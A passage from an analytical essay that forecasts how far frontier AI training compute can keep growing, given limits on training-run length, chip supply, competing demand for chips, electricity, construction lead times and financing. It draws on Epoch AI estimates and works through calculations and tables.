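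Chip speed should keep improving, though unevenly. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic also raises speed, but a developer can make that switch only once.

### Why nine months is long enough

A long training run commits a developer to the methods and chips available when it began, while rivals who start later can use better ones. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much hardware performance each year. At those rates, waiting a year makes the same budget about 4 times as effective.

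A short calculation shows what this implies. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and starts training d years before it. A longer run does more operations, in proportion to d, but each is worth less because the developer had to start earlier. The value of the run is proportional to

d × 4.05^(−d)

This is largest when d = 1/ln(4.05) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate. Uncertainty in the inputs gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

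The peak is quite flat:

| Length of run | Operations | Value of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 47% | 80% |
| 6 months | 70% | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% | 100% |
| 12 months | 140% | 94% |
| 18 months | 209% | 70% |

Extending a training run from six months to 8.6 nominally increases compute by 43 percent but improves the result by only about 6 percent. Developers therefore have little reason to extend runs to the limit, and extra FLOP from longer runs are worth less than those from more chips.

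Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, training time would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from 5-fold to 3.6-fold a year. The institute notes that developers could avoid this slowdown by building clusters faster or spreading each run over more clusters. They can also add new chips partway through a run, so old hardware is a weaker reason to end a run than old methods. If only the methods mattered, the best length for a run would be about 11 months.

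The trend implies training runs of about six months by spring 2026, but Musk said that xAI's largest model would need only about two months of pre-training. This covers only one company and only pre-training, but it suggests that xAI's growth in compute was coming from more chips rather than longer runs.

### How long can runs outgrow the chip supply?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that capital spending at the largest cloud companies is growing about 70 percent a year. Each dollar also buys 49 percent more performance each year. Together, these trends explain the growth in chip supply, with the computing power sold each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year (1.70 × 1.49). If spending stopped growing, that rate would fall to about 1.5-fold a year.

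The 2.5-fold rate is down from about 6-fold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

If the compute used in a training run grows 5-fold a year and a developer's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, either the run's share of those chips or its length has to double each year. How long that can continue depends on the run's current share. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 400,000 a year later, so it probably had around 200,000 in mid-2024, when it was training GPT-4.5. That run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips, or 20 to 50 percent of the estimated total.

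Josh You of Epoch AI made a similar estimate, telling the publication Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 (40 percent) of the roughly 500,000 GPUs that OpenAI had at the start of 2025. He thought it would more likely tie up about half of them for three months, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible" given the company's other needs.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study from 2024, assumes that a developer could put up to 80 percent of its compute into one run. Going from 40 to 80 percent is a single doubling, which lasts:

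| Growth of the developer's chips | Length of runs | Growth needed in the run's share | Years until it reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | constant | 2.0-fold a year | 1.0 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 1.4-fold longer each year | 1.4-fold a year | 1.9 |
| 4-fold a year | constant | 1.25-fold a year | 3.1 |
| 4-fold a year | 1.4-fold longer each year | none | no limit |

The lower rows describe OpenAI more closely. Its computing power grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expects about the same growth in 2026. But OpenAI can outgrow the industry only by increasing its share of the world's chips, which was 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025. If its computing power grows 4-fold a year and the world's grows 2.5-fold, OpenAI will have a third of the total in about two years. A third is the 2024 study's best guess for the share held by the best-supplied company.

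Epoch AI has made a similar calculation for OpenAI and Anthropic together. If they start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world's stock triples, they would have about 80 percent within five years. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach that share in about three years.

At the end of 2025, a developer like OpenAI could still increase its training compute in three ways beyond the growth in the world's chip capacity. It could double the share of its chips used in one run, increase its share of the world's chips about 2.6-fold, and lengthen its runs from about four months to 8.6. Together, these would increase training compute nearly 11-fold. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and the world's chip capacity grows 2.5-fold, the developer has to make up a factor of two each year. It could do so for about 3.4 years, until spring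 2029.

Growth could continue for longer than that, because actual runs have used less compute than the available chips allow. At 40 percent utilization, 40 percent of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents could have done 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 128 days. That is about three times what the largest run would have used at the end of 2025 with 5-fold growth from Grok 4. This gap adds a year and a half, which moves the date to late 2030. Both dates require one company to put four fifths of its chips into a single run for almost nine months. If companies will commit at most 40 percent of their chips, the limit comes a year sooner.

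### Experiments and users need the same chips

Final training runs account for a small part of what developers spend on compute. Investor documents and press reports suggest that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on serving its models, and about $2 billion on research compute. (The research figure rests on a guess by Epoch AI about how OpenAI spread the cost over several years.) *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the runs that produced released models at 9.6 percent of OpenAI's $5 billion for training and research. Most of the rest went on experiments, data generation and unreleased models.

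This fits with GPT-4.5 using about a third of OpenAI's chips, because the run lasted only about a third of the year. Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, using documents from their stock market listings. Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research and training compute, and 12.3 percent of the $216 million that Z.ai spent. Their share of computing operations is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

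Developers probably can't sustain the growth in final runs for long by cutting back on experiments, because they use experiments to find out which methods work at scale before they commit hundreds of millions of dollars to a run. Raising the share of compute that goes to final runs from 10 to 40 percent would cover two years of the gap. A company that copies others can skip some experiments, but the leaders have nobody to copy. Copying may be why MiniMax's share is higher, although Z.ai's is not much above OpenAI's.

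Training faces stronger competition for chips from serving users. One estimate quoted by the publication Transformer put serving at 44 percent of OpenAI's compute. Since then, Anthropic's annualized revenue has risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter, and the price of renting a GPU rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI found in a May 2026 analysis that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

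xAI's decision about its first large data center shows which use pays better. The company built Colossus 1 to train its own models, but in 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. At that price, keeping the chips for a three-month training run would mean giving up as much as $3.75 billion in rent, over seven times the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

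Newer chips are relieving some of this pressure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If serving efficiency improves faster than demand grows, developers will have more chips left for training, but so far demand seems to be growing faster.

### Electricity

The 2024 study estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts of power. The estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but the study projected that chips would be 4 times as efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic would double that efficiency, and that the run would last 3 times as long. Together, these changes reduce the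 power needed by a factor of 24.

The 2024 study expected campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and the largest sites are on course for the lower part of that range. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the Amazon site built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, could supply its computing hardware with 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, compared with 946 at Colossus 2 and 824 at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Cooling adds another 20 to 40 percent to these figures.

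A run that needs 6 gigawatts would probably have to use several sites, and the study found no technical barrier to this. In its deliberately pessimistic case, data centers sit on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, and sharing each update to the model takes 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run could still make 240 million updates, enough to reach 6 × 10³¹ FLOP with 60 million tokens in each update. The links between sites would need far more capacity than a single network switch provides, but extra fibre is cheap compared with the chips.

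Getting electricity to the sites is harder than generating it. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, but a new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection. A new transmission line takes about ten years, and a large transformer takes up to two. Developers are responding by generating their own power. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest projects proposed in the first half of 2026 were still planned to operate entirely off the grid.

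Paying for power is less of a problem. The 2024 study estimated that by 2030 the power supply would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips, so a developer that can afford the chips can probably afford the power too.

Epoch AI projected in 2024 that US data center capacity could grow from about 40 gigawatts to as much as 90 by 2030. Other uses would need about 60 of those 90 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI, so a 6-gigawatt training run would use a fifth of the country's AI capacity.

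### Chip factories and construction

The 2024 study identified two bottlenecks in chip production. *Packaging*, which is done in specialised plants, joins a processor to its memory chips in a single unit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60 percent a year through 2026. *High-bandwidth memory* is the fast memory in that unit, and forecasts put its growth at 45 to 60 percent a year. Ordinary chip-making capacity was much less of a constraint, since Nvidia's H100s needed only about 5 percent of TSMC's capacity for that generation of technology.

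From this, the researchers expected the number of AI chips produced to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. With chips also getting about 1.4 times as fast each year, total computing power would grow 1.8- to 2.8-fold a year. Actual growth has been 2.5-fold, in the upper half of that range, so shortages have probably raised prices and caused delays without stopping growth.

Chip supply is well ahead of the pace that the study's main forecast requires. The study calculated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would take almost 20 million H100 equivalents. If one developer could get a fifth of the supply, the worldwide total would have to be about 100 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in autumn 2027.

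Single sites have also grown quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that computing performance doubled every nine months, while cost and power doubled every year. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing performance at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. If training runs also get 1.4 times longer each year, training compute could grow 4.6-fold a year at a single site.

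Plans for the next sites point to slower growth. Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100 equivalents, and the largest site due by January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million. That is about 2.2-fold growth a year. Companies may enlarge their plans, but they have little time left to start a new site of that size, since gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) bases its forecast on long construction times. A developer can rent a few thousand GPUs almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data center takes one to two years, upgrading a chip factory about two, and building a new one four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it, so investors who want to see results before funding the next step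 wait longer each time. OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 at past growth rates, but around 2035 with these delays.

So far, events have gone against this forecast. It assumed that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but the company committed to about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 amount. The article also projected that Hyperion would be ready in late 2029 or 2030, while Epoch AI now expects it in 2028. The Abilene site, by contrast, is close to its schedule. The argument could still prove right, because the largest delays it predicts come from building chip factories, and developers are not yet at a scale that requires many new ones. It also allowed for training runs to keep growing 5-fold for one to two years by using a larger share of each developer's chips.

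### Cost and debt

The cost of the largest training runs is rising 3.5-fold a year. This is what 5-fold growth in compute requires when a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much each year. Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million in mid-2025. On the same trend, the largest run would cost:

| Date | Cost of the largest run |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | $1.7 billion |
| Mid-2027 | $6 billion |
| Mid-2028 | $21 billion |
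| Mid-2029 | $74 billion |
| Mid-2030 | $257 billion |

The 2029 run would cost more than OpenAI's entire compute budget for 2026. A company could pay for it only if its revenue had multiplied by then, or if investors expected its revenue to multiply.

The industry already spends so much that multiplying its spending would be hard. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put capital spending by the large cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for the year and reported that this would still not buy enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI, which also counted other companies, expected AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output.

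Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the whole industry's. Even 4-fold annual growth would then require capital spending to rise 2.7-fold a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2029, or about 7 percent of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

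Companies are also running out of their own money to spend. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. Axios cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had already reduced investors' demand for its shares.

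A shortage of financing could stop growth in training compute more suddenly than a shortage of power or chips. A late grid connection delays one site by months, but if lenders lost confidence, many companies would have to cut their orders at once. Sites already under construction would still add compute for a year or two, which would reduce the effect on training runs at first.

### The forecasts compared with events

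The 2024 study concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It estimated a separate ceiling for each constraint:

| Constraint | Largest run possible in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within and between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

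The power ceiling for training across several sites assumes that the best-supplied company gets a third of AI data center capacity and uses 80 percent of that share, or 26 percent of the total, for one run. That 80 percent is a larger share than OpenAI is known to have put into a single run. The chip estimate also uses 80 percent, but gives one developer between 10 and 40 percent of the world's supply. The study left open whether anyone would want to pay for such a run. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* later reached a similar conclusion, that growth could continue until 2030, and listed a change in investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons it might not.

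Other forecasts show growth slowing around 2028. A forum essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, calculates that the computing power of frontier training systems was on course to grow 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or about 3.55-fold a year. It projected that the Abilene site would reach 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP per second in 2026, enough for a training run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's projection for the site in November 2026 was close to this, at about one million H100 equivalents, or 10²¹ FLOP per second.

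*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that the company's compute will grow at roughly the past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The paper examines how this would affect the *time horizon* of AI agents. An agent's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the agent completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

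Their model has two parts. An agent's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. If both kinds of compute grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to theirs:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

Growth rates here are logarithmic. If compute growth slowed from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year, for example, the time horizon of AI agents would double every 12 months instead of every seven. Under OpenAI's projections, agents that can do a month-long task half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For agents that succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay would be seven years.

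Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share the same methods. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, although the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models. The assumption that progress in algorithms depends only on compute for experiments is more questionable. If AI systems could do much of the research themselves and find better methods with the same chips, the delays would be shorter, but the model excludes that possibility by design.

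The forecasts disagree less than they seem to, because they describe different rates. This table starts from Grok 4 in July 2025 and gives the largest run at the end of 2030, along with the power it would need on the 2024 study's assumptions about efficiency:

| Growth in training compute | Largest run at the end of 2030 | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 gigawatts |
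| 3-fold a year | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 6 gigawatts |
| 5-fold until the end of 2028, then 2.5-fold | 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 23 gigawatts |
| 5-fold a year | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 93 gigawatts |

Reaching the study's 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP now requires growth of only 3-fold a year, so it looks achievable even if the historical pace has already ended. Growing 5-fold a year until the end of 2030 would require twice the study's highest estimate of the power one developer could obtain, and a single run would cost several hundred billion dollars. There will probably be enough chips for a few more years of 5-fold growth, but developers would have to take them away from paying customers and their own experiments. Growth of around 3-fold a year would take far fewer chips from those uses, and the few known details of GPT-6 Astra also suggest a rate of about 3-fold.
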